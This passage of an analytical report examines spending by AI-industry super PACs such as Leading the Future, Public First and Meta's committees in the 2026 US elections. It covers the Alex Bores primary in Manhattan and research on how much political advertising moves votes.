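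The restriction matters less than it seems, even if Public First Action follows it exactly. Anthropic's $40 million can pay for education that other donors would otherwise have to fund, which frees their money for elections. It also lets the nonprofit campaign more under the tax rules, because campaigning becomes a smaller share of its activity. Still, Anthropic has less control over the ads than a company that gives to a super PAC, and it's an overstatement to say that Anthropic paid for them.

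Public First's super PACs spent roughly $24 million on federal races by late October. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future accounted for about $27.6 million of that, if one subtracts the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election from its total. That leaves about $23 million for Public First, which spent another $1.1 million on the general election by October 26.

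That last figure is small compared with what the group promised. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in July the group announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. The nonprofit may have spent some of that on issue ads, which don't count as election spending. But an announced sum can impress candidates and reporters even if the group never spends it, so the filings are a better guide to what voters saw.

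### Meta and the state races

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, concentrated on state politics. It has four super PACs, including Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. The New York Times reported that the company planned to put $65 million into them, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. When the company launched its national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, a Meta vice president complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Quartz.

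Reported spending was much lower, at least early on. Forge the Future Project had spent about $1.3 million in Texas by February 23, and Meta gave Making Our Tomorrow $750,000 that month, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for the state's legislative races. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone into state races, most of it from Meta and Google, according to a count Jenkins attributes to the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies.

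Meta has more at stake in the states than most AI companies do. It owns data centre campuses in Texas, where the legislature is due to take up data centres in 2027. Leading the Future wants Congress to set AI policy, but it has also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for legislatures in eight states and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. Until Congress preempts state laws, an industry that wants lighter rules has to win in the states too.

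| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | One national framework for AI | Stronger safeguards and a continued role for states | State lawmakers who support the AI industry |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic (to the nonprofit, not for elections) | Meta |
| Announced | Over $140 million raised | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 | $65 million planned |
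| In super PAC filings | $80.8 million raised | $24.3 million received from the nonprofit | $1.3 million spent in Texas by late February |
| Spent on federal races | $37.6 million | About $24 million by late October | State races only |

Several smaller groups also wanted stricter rules. Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June with support from union members and some current and former OpenAI employees. It had less than $400,000 on hand at the end of June (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Tomorrow Together, which had already attacked House Republicans over AI, bought $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026).

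Anthropic also has a more conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Employees fund it and may each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Estimates of the industry's total spending vary with what they include. In June, the Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) reported that 17 groups had raised more than $237 million. In August, Tech Influence Watch counted $107 million for federal races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports over $180 million in gifts from AI companies and wealthy individuals to super PACs and nonprofits.

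### What the ads were about

Most of the AI super PAC ads collected by the Tech Oversight Project do not discuss or highlight AI as a campaign issue, its researchers told Jenkins. The group opened a public library of the ads in June, and by August it had collected more than 175, for both federal and state candidates. The group acknowledges in *AI Super PACs* (2026) that it can't catalogue every digital ad. It could easily miss an AI message that a committee showed only to a small, receptive audience, the way Fairshake targeted ads at crypto owners in California.

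Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and also found that the ads often didn't mention AI. In her examples, the message depended heavily on the audience. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for the House, because he "fought back against MAGA". Leading the Future funded both that ad and the one that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

Public First's committees did the same. Defending Our Values ran an ad for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican in the San Antonio area, and Jobs and Democracy ran one for Colin Allred, a Democrat in Dallas. Neither ad mentioned AI. Koltai writes that the network's ads appeared to support or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted.

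Other ads used typical local campaign themes. Wieder reports that one AI-funded ad in Oregon praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman, for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". Viewers could not have guessed from the ad that an AI group had paid for it, or which side of the regulation debate the group was on.

The main exception was the Bores race, where both networks sometimes advertised about AI. An early attack ad argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

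Each network can fairly accuse the other of keeping its real subject out of its ads. But Leading the Future spent more and supported more candidates, so more people probably saw its ads.

Some polling supports the idea that AI money itself puts voters off. Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped, according to an Intercept report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Guardrails Alliance had an interest in that result, and people often overstate how much a single fact would change their vote. But if the poll is even roughly right, both networks had a reason to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

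### How candidates show where they stand

The Texas Tribune gives several examples of campaign website passages that show a network where a candidate stands on AI. Jessica Steinmann, whom American Mission supported with about $511,000 in ads, calls in her website's AI section for cutting regulations so that the United States can stay ahead of China. Jace Yarbrough, who received almost $130,000 in support from the same committee, lists beating China on AI investment and development among his priorities.

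Allred gave a more precise signal. His website had a chatbot in the form of his puppy, running on Anthropic's model Claude, that offered a suggested question about his plans for AI. The answer included a federal framework that does not preempt state regulations, which is close to Public First Action's position. This also distinguished him somewhat from his opponent in the Democratic runoff, Representative Julie Johnson, who had called for a federal framework in a House speech. Jobs and Democracy spent close to $150,000 supporting Allred.

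All of this was public, and any voter in Dallas could have asked the chatbot the same question. But a voter who relied on the committee's ad would have learned nothing about his AI policy.

Websites can also be poor guides to how a candidate will vote. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican in the Houston area. She told the Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override many state laws, which Public First Action wants to preserve. The network may have cared more about her support for safeguards than her view on preemption, or it may have misjudged her.

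In Florida's race for governor, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman and the frontrunner for his party's nomination. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to a Politico report that Jenkins relays. One network may have misread Donalds. Both may also have wanted a good relationship with the likely next governor, whatever his exact position was.

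Public First said it supported Celeste Maloy in Utah because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. Phil Lyman, her primary opponent, suspected it was because Stewart, the network's co-founder, had held her seat in Congress before her. Lyman lost to Maloy and is not a neutral critic, but outsiders have little way to check either explanation because the network's ads are mostly about other subjects.

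### Payments through two Delaware companies

The Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint concerns who received Leading the Future's money. Federal law requires super PACs to report whom they pay. Think Big reported that 96.8 percent of its spending, about $6.5 million, went to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission reported that 94.4 percent, more than $4.1 million, went to Summit Ridge Media Group.

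Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, a few weeks before the ads began. Both used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. No other federal committee had reported paying Summit Ridge. The only other client the Campaign Legal Center found was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds.

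The complaint alleges that the companies are shells that pass the money to other firms, and that the super PACs broke the law by not naming those firms. The sums have grown since then. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept reported in October that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through the two companies. The amounts it gave, $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, total $38.7 million.

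Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, but it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. The FEC lacked the quorum to act on the complaint, so the allegation remains untested. The pattern of payments is suspicious, and it's hard to see how two new companies with no public presence could have provided so many services by themselves. But a new company can lawfully work for a single client, and the complaint's claim that there were hidden subcontractors is an inference that doesn't identify any of them.

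The arrangement would hide the network's contractors but not its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation. Politicians also press consultants to work for only one party, so a network that supports both parties would be an awkward client. The contractors' names could still matter to voters, because a consultant who works for both a super PAC and the candidate it supports can be a sign of illegal coordination. The names could also show whether the same people wrote the ads for Gober and McAdams.

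## The primary in New York's 12th district

Most candidates in the races the AI networks entered had little reason to tell voters who was paying for the ads, but Alex Bores had a strong one because he was the only congressional candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat. He told Democrats in Manhattan who was attacking him and why, but lost the primary on June 23, 2026, by four percentage points. The race is a useful test of what happens when a target names the sponsor, but a much weaker test of whether voters want strict AI rules, because the winner wanted them too.

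### The network's first target

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. Michigan Public reports that it has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is also a safe seat for Democrats. Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire.

Bores, a former computer engineer who represented the Upper East Side in the state Assembly, entered the race in October 2025. He had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents, and he promised to work for AI rules in Congress. Leading the Future soon announced that it would oppose him. Speaking to WIRED in November, he thanked the group "for their partnership in raising up the issue" (quoted in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12*, 2026).

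Bores wrote a prominent state AI law, and winning the election would have put him in Congress, which could override that law. His election would not have given New York any more power over AI.

### From AI rules to deportations

The network's first ad was about its own issue, AI regulation. Its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent nearly $120,000 in December 2025 on the ad, which warned of a "patchwork" of state AI rules. Bores had expected the network to attack him on other subjects, because polls showed that people wanted AI rules. The network's second ad, in January, attacked him on something other than AI.

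Think Big spent $326,000 on that ad, which said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE" at his former employer, the data company Palantir. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. Federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and Bores and most of his rivals wanted to abolish ICE. A link to the agency could badly hurt a Democrat running in Manhattan.

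The ad exaggerated a real weakness. According to City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026), Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019 and became one of a few people leading its federal government work. Bores says he worked on contracts with agencies such as the Justice Department but never on the ICE contract. His campaign says he refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract.

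He said in 2022 that he quit Palantir when it decided to renew the ICE contract without the safeguards he wanted, but the renewal came in August 2019, five months after he left. His campaign says he expected the renewal. People had been criticising the contract publicly for two years by then, and he left with another job lined up.

Bores's campaign could do little to stop the ad. It sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims "false and defamatory", and wrote to the television stations too. It complained that the group had bought the airtime late on a Friday so that stations could not pull the ad over the weekend. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto responded by accusing Bores of hypocrisy and demanding that he disclose all his work for Palantir, but did not identify any ICE project that Bores had worked on. In the same statement he attacked Bores for wanting to hand AI oversight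 to "Albany bureaucrats", so reporters heard about AI regulation, the sponsor's issue, together with the issue in the ad.

The attack on Bores for having worked at Palantir also gave him an easy reply, because one of Leading the Future's backers was Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supports Trump. Vlasto said that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. City & State called this "a technical distinction", which seems right, since both groups belong to the same network. Bores's own campaign received $15,200 from Palantir employees on its first day, slightly more than 1 percent of what he raised.

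### Advertising about the advertiser

Other groups then began buying ads for Bores. They included Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC, a smaller committee called Dream NYC, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by Chris Larsen. Larsen is an Anthropic investor and a co-founder of Ripple, one of Fairshake's largest donors.

By the televised debate on June 4, these ads were hard to avoid. Fortune (2026) reports that three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores. In the first, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The next two supported him, and in one a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump’s megadonors".

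That ad from Bores's supporters told viewers who was behind the other side's advertising and what industry it came from, which no federal rule requires. It also appealed to the most salient subject in the race, Trump, giving viewers who cared nothing about AI a reason to resent the attacks on Bores.

His rivals could use the same argument against him. Micah Lasher, a state Assembly member from the Upper West Side, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, pointed to Larsen's money and suggested that Bores would serve the crypto industry. Bores could hardly object to voters judging candidates by their backers. Technology money was a less useful campaign issue for him than it had been in January, because it now funded support for him as well as attacks on him.

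### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the race range from less than $10 million to nearly $30 million. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gives figures from the week before the vote. *Micah takes Manhattan* (City & State, 2026) gives Politico's tally from primary night. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) give later figures.

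| Account | Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million, including Larsen's group |
| Brown and colleagues | June 17 | $7.6 million | Over $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged by Larsen |
| City & State | June 23 | About $8 million | About $18 million, including Larsen's group |
| Rogelberg | June 26 | $8 million | $19 million |
| Stan | November 5 | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million, from Public First |

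The sources agree fairly well on the spending against Bores, after allowing for their dates. They disagree mostly about which of his supporters to count. Adding Larsen's $3.5 million pledge to Stan's $15 million gives $18.5 million, close to the two totals from the week of the primary. Sledge's $21.3 million covers only the two main networks, which implies about $13 million from Public First. That is still about $2 million less than Stan's figure, possibly because the two sources treat smaller allied groups differently.

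A reasonable estimate of the spending is $8 million against Bores and $18 million to $19 million for him. The total is about $250 for every vote cast in the primary. By comparison, Bores's own campaign had spent $1.9 million by June 3, and Lasher's had spent $1.6 million.

### The result and the polls

Lasher won 41,940 votes (38.9 percent) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9 percent). Schlossberg received 10.9 percent, the public health expert Nina Schwalbe 7.2 percent, and George Conway, a former Republican known for opposing Trump, 6.1 percent.

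The published polls do not establish what effect the ads had, because they begin in February 2026, two months after the first attack, and they disagree. Three polls in late February put Bores at 11, 11 and 20 percent. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* includes two polls, one provided by each network in March, and each suggests that the network's own ads were working. Bores led in Public First's poll but not in Leading the Future's.

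It is safer to compare polls by the same firm. GQR and Hart Research each published two:

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR, May 12–14 | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% |
| Result, June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% |

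Bores and Lasher both gained support while the network was attacking Bores. In the GQR polls, Bores rose by 15 points and Lasher by 12. In the Hart polls, Bores rose by 2 and Lasher by 6. With samples of 400 to 500 people, the differences between those gains could easily be due to chance. Much of the movement probably came from voters leaving Schlossberg or making up their minds, though 32 percent were still undecided in Emerson's poll five weeks before the primary.

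### Did the attacks defeat Bores or make him famous?

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Politico went further, saying that "Big Tech won the race". The margin was small enough to make this possible, since Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, or 2 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead. A network that spends about $75 per voter on attack ads might well change that many votes.

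The groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million into helping Lasher, who had once worked for him. Including that money, outside groups spent about as much for Bores as they did against him and for Lasher combined. If money decided the race, it would be odd to credit only the AI network's spending.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The earliest published poll did have Bores at 9 percent, but it also had Lasher at 8 percent, and nobody was running a national campaign against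 Lasher.

Reporters also thought the attacks had raised Bores's profile, and they almost certainly did. The attacks made an Assembly member with one notable law into a national figure. They also probably brought in much of the money that rival groups spent on him, so many voters may have learned about him from friendly ads. The network's decision to attack him could therefore have helped him even if each of its ads lost him votes. The available polls cannot show whether the gain was larger than the loss.

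Calvin also took Leading the Future's silence after the vote as a sign that the group knew it wasn't responsible for the result. That may be reading too much into the silence, since a group that wants lighter AI rules had little reason to celebrate Lasher's victory, whatever caused it.

Local politics is a simpler explanation. Lasher had worked for both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Walsh (2026), in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won*, credits the Upper West Side's political clubs and the older, reliable voters they turn out. She lives there and was happy about the result, but she has some evidence. Almost half of the district's 38,340 early voters were over 65. There was also a precedent in 2022, when new district lines forced two incumbents into the same primary and Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney of the Upper East Side, with no AI money involved.

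Nadler's clubs on the West Side don't fully explain the result. Lasher also won many precincts on the Upper East Side that observers had expected to go to Bores, who represented the area in Albany. Months of ads about ICE might have lost Bores votes there, but Bloomberg's money and Lasher's endorsements could have had the same effect.

Lasher's local strength probably explains most of his vote. The attacks could still have decided a race this close, but the evidence doesn't show that they did.

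### Lasher's record on AI

Lasher was not the AI industry's candidate. Axios reports that he co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. He also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. His reference to two companies simplified who had paid for the ads. During the campaign, Bores couldn't name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed when an interviewer asked him for one.

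Bores had written the bill and made AI a large part of his campaign, while the winner had only added his name to it, as any legislator can with a popular bill. Leading the Future may have kept a specialist out of Congress and got a member who will vote the same way but spend less time on AI. Even that gain may be modest. Molly White told Michigan Public before the primary that one fairly junior member was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI regulation.

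Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". Lasher, who owed nothing to either network, won the general election in November with about 77 percent of the vote.

About 74 percent of primary voters chose Bores or Lasher, both of whom had sponsored the RAISE Act. This makes it hard to interpret Bores's defeat as a vote against AI rules, though it isn't evidence that people voted for them either. A Democrat who wanted strict rules could vote for Lasher with little sacrifice on that issue.

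Naming the sponsor could also achieve only so much in this race. When Californians learned in 1994 that Philip Morris was behind Proposition 188, they knew to vote against it. Learning that AI investors were attacking Bores gave Manhattan Democrats a reason to sympathise with him, but no reason to think Lasher would do what the investors wanted. A fairer test of naming the sponsor would be a race in which the network's money helped a candidate who opposed state AI laws against one who supported them.

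## Whether the advertising wins races

A single race, such as Alex Bores's in Manhattan, can't show how many votes advertising moves, because nobody can rerun it without the ads. Political scientists instead estimate the effect by randomly choosing who receives a campaign's message. Their experiments find small effects, though probably larger ones when voters know little about the candidates. The 2026 results are weaker evidence than either side suggests, because the AI networks mostly supported candidates who were already likely to win, and a national swing to the Democrats decided many of the other races.

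### Contact by mail, phone and door-knocking

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign mailed, phoned or visited a random part of a list of voters, and researchers compared that group's votes with those of the voters who weren't contacted.

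In general elections, contacting voters in the two months before election day raised a candidate's vote share by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). The best guess is one vote gained for every 800 people contacted. Contact earlier in the year seemed to raise vote share by about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the gain had disappeared by election day in the studies that checked.

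Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election can rely on party labels. By the autumn most people know which candidate belongs to their party and have heard the main arguments, so they learn little from one more leaflet. In a primary all the candidates usually belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose between them.

The average effect in primaries was much larger, at 4.5 points, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, and the average combines only seven estimates from five studies, none of them about television. Three very imprecise estimates, of 18 to 42 points, raise the average. The two most precise were 0.4 points for recorded phone calls and 1.4 for mail. Ballot measures, which also have no party labels, provide better support for the explanation. The 23 estimates for them average 3.2 points, with an interval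 from 1.4 to 5.0.

Kalla and Broockman also found an exception in general elections. Campaigns could persuade people when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who would object to it. A group could try this against a candidate whose AI policy his own party's voters disliked, but it would have to talk about AI, which both networks usually avoided.

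### What video ads do

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked about the candidates. Across 59 experiments, an ad moved vote intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the direction its sponsor wanted, too little to distinguish statistically from zero. Ads from outside groups did not clearly work better or worse than ads from the candidates.

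The researchers found no clear sign of larger effects during the primaries either. But this is a weak test of ads in a House primary, because the presidential candidates were already famous and they asked people how they would vote in November.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers less famous candidates. It analyses 617 ads that 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people through the company Swayable. It includes every test in Swayable's archive, so the campaigns could not hide the ads that failed. In 2018, the average ad for an office below president moved vote choice by 2.3 points. In 2020, the average effect was 1.2 points for those offices and 0.8 points for president. People answered right after watching, so the effects on actual votes are much smaller.

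Some ads worked much better than others. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the standard deviation of the true effects in 2018 as 1.4 points, compared with the average effect of 2.3 points. But nobody could reliably have picked the best ads in advance. Whether an ad was positive or negative, or about issues or the candidate, predicted little about its effect, and what worked in one election often failed in the next. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a typical Senate campaign should spend more than 10 percent of its media budget on testing.

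Ad testing is especially useful for a proxy-issue sponsor. A candidate may not want to be known for the subject that tests best, but a group that only cares about AI policy can run whichever ad wins the most votes, whether it is about border security or insulin. The group may also have enough money to test many ads and show the best one widely.

The best evidence on actual votes comes from a study of television ads between 2000 and 2018 by Lynn Vavreck and two co-authors, described in The New Republic. The study compared neighbouring counties in different television markets. Such counties can be politically similar, yet one may see many more ads for a candidate because its stations also serve a city where the campaign is advertising. Across more than 4,500 races, a lead of 100 airings in the last two months added about 0.02 percentage points to a candidate's vote share in presidential races,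 0.04 to 0.06 in Senate races and 0.08 to 0.09 in House races.

The difference is probably because voters know less about candidates for Congress, so they are more likely to learn something new from an ad. Vavreck told the magazine that the effects "are small and go away quickly" but can still matter in a close race. Drawing on the same study, Hewitt and colleagues put the cost at about $200 per net vote in a Senate race. These results are all for general elections, and nobody has measured the cost per vote in House primaries as carefully.

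### Why primaries should be the best place to spend

If little-known candidates and missing party labels make ads more effective, money should matter most in a primary for an open seat. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so each vote gained counts for more. Suppose a group spends $600,000 and gains one vote for every $200. Those 3,000 votes are 1 percent of the vote in a general election with 300,000 voters, but 5 percent in a primary with 60,000. In a safe seat, they can decide who goes to Congress.

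Some primaries don't fit this description. An incumbent such as Val Hoyle of Oregon, whom Leading the Future supported, is already known to many of her party's voters. An endorsement can also guide voters who can't choose by party, as Trump's may have done for Chris Gober in Texas. Money should matter most in a race between unknown candidates with no dominant endorsement and no equally rich group on the other side.

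The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone into contested general elections by late October. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups were avoiding attention because the public had turned against AI. That may be true, but primaries would have been a better use of the money even if AI had been popular.

The general election spending is harder to explain as an attempt to win votes. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Candidates there didn't need the help, so the spending makes more sense as a way to earn their goodwill or improve the network's record of wins.

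### Twenty-five wins and one defeat

By early July 2026, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates for Congress. CNBC reported that 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting for theirs. That is a 96 percent success rate in the 26 decided races, but it is very little evidence of whether the ads helped.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 26 candidates had a 90 percent chance of winning without the ads. If the ads had no effect, the expected number of winners would be 23.4 (26 × 0.9), and there would be about one chance in four that at least 25 would win. If the ads raised each candidate's chance to 95 percent, the expected number would be 24.7, only 1.3 more. One season of results is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

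The 90 percent figure is invented but plausible, because the network chose its candidates after seeing who was running, who had endorsements and often who was ahead. Its rival, Public First, had a similar record. It had been active in 11 races by then, and its candidate had won all of them except Bores's.

Molly White's tracker, which combines crypto and AI money, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. *Election results* covers the primaries and runoffs for 88 of the seats on the November ballot. The groups achieved their goal in 80 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in the other four. But 28 percent of the $133.8 million they spent at that stage was on the losing side. They won most often where they spent little, and many of their failures were in expensive races.

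### The Illinois primaries

Both industries suffered some of their few clear defeats in the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026. Leading the Future supported two former House members who wanted to return. Melissa Bean won, and Jesse Jackson Jr. was the only losing candidate in the network's July record. Both were already known to voters, and ads should matter most for candidates who are unknown.

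Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported in May that the network had done better in Republican primaries. It had won all three it entered in Texas and North Carolina in March, then spent $1.1 million in Georgia supporting Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, who won nominations for safe Republican seats. This could mean that Republicans responded better to the ads, or that the network was better at identifying Republican favourites.

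The crypto network Fairshake did worse in Illinois, where it spent $10.3 million to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Senate nomination and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in the 7th congressional district. Both won their primaries and then their seats, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She wrote that it was unclear at the time whether voters were rejecting technology money or the network had attacked strong candidates.

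Illinois is useful evidence because heavy spending failed in the kind of election where advertising is most likely to work. The ads may still have moved some voters, and Stratton might have won by more without them. The industry also did reasonably well in such races overall. By White's count, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million in crypto spending on competitive primaries and runoffs, or 64 percent, supported the winning side.

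### The competitive races in November

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives results for twelve competitive races, which forecasters had rated as toss-ups or as only leaning to one party, as of the morning after the general election. The side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine, won two and had a mixed result in one. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

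Two facts weaken these figures as evidence of whether the money wins races. First, more than $64 million went into a single race, for the Senate in Ohio, so the dollar totals mostly reflect that one defeat. In Kansas, AI groups had spent only $81,000, too little to test whether the spending works. Second, in all nine losses the groups had backed a Republican who lost to a Democrat.

*What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reported that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. In a sweep that large, a network that had backed Republicans in close races would have lost most of them whether or not its ads worked.

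White's fuller analysis of November 13 is the better source on Fairshake. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. If each of those 18 had been a coin toss, it would have won about nine. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates. It won only one of the four competitive general elections, the Nebraska Senate race, where it spent almost $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn.

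The crypto industry did better in competitive primaries than in competitive general elections. That fits the experiments, but the swing to the Democrats could also explain it, because the swing could defeat a Republican in November but not decide a spring primary between two Republicans.

The table shows seven contested seats where the AI networks spent money, some of it for the primary. It combines figures from White and from Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026).

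| Seat | Leading the Future | Public First | November winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
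| Colorado, 8th district | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Leading the Future's side won one of its four races, and Public First's side won two of its four. Party explains these results much better than spending does. A Democrat won every race except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future and lost.

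### South Carolina and "Data Center Darline"

The AI industry spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Two of Leading the Future's committees, American Mission and Building the Future, supported Graham through her primary runoff and the general election. Sataua puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Andrews beat Graham by 51.1 percent to 46.7.

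Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", using the AI industry's support for Graham against her. The money may therefore have lost Graham some votes while the ads won her others. The experiments can measure only the effect of the ads, because people who see an ad in a survey don't usually also see the opponent's attack on whoever paid for it.

Even on favourable assumptions, the money was too little to win her the election. At $200 per vote, $4.8 million would have gained her 24,000 votes if all of it had gone into the general election. That would have closed a 4.4-point gap only if about 545,000 people had voted, and a statewide election in South Carolina draws well over a million voters.

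It is also hard to say whether she lost because of the backlash against data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win key races, and on the same day voters rejected them in nearly every local ballot measure. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had run ads against technology companies or data centres. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa, where AI groups had spent very little. The backlash may have helped Andrews, but the national swing could have been enough by itself.

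### Sherrod Brown's return

Sherrod Brown's two latest Senate races are the closest thing to a repeated test. Fairshake's network spent about $40 million to help defeat him in Ohio in 2024 and then announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." In 2026 he beat the Republican Jon Husted in the special election for JD Vance's former seat. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million on that election, the most it has ever spent on a single race.

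The same candidate lost in Ohio when the industry spent less and won there when it spent more. But in 2024 Trump was on the ballot and carried the state easily, while in 2026 he was an unpopular president in a midterm election, and Husted had to answer ads about the FirstEnergy scandal. These differences could easily outweigh the effect of the advertising in both years, so the results don't show that the ads backfired.

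Husted might have lost by more without crypto's help. At $200 per vote, $64 million would be worth 320,000 votes, but that estimate applies to an advertising advantage over the other side, and Brown's side advertised heavily too. The second race still undermines Fairshake's account of the first, because if the national mood can explain why $64 million failed, it can also explain why $40 million seemed to succeed.

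### What the networks said about the results

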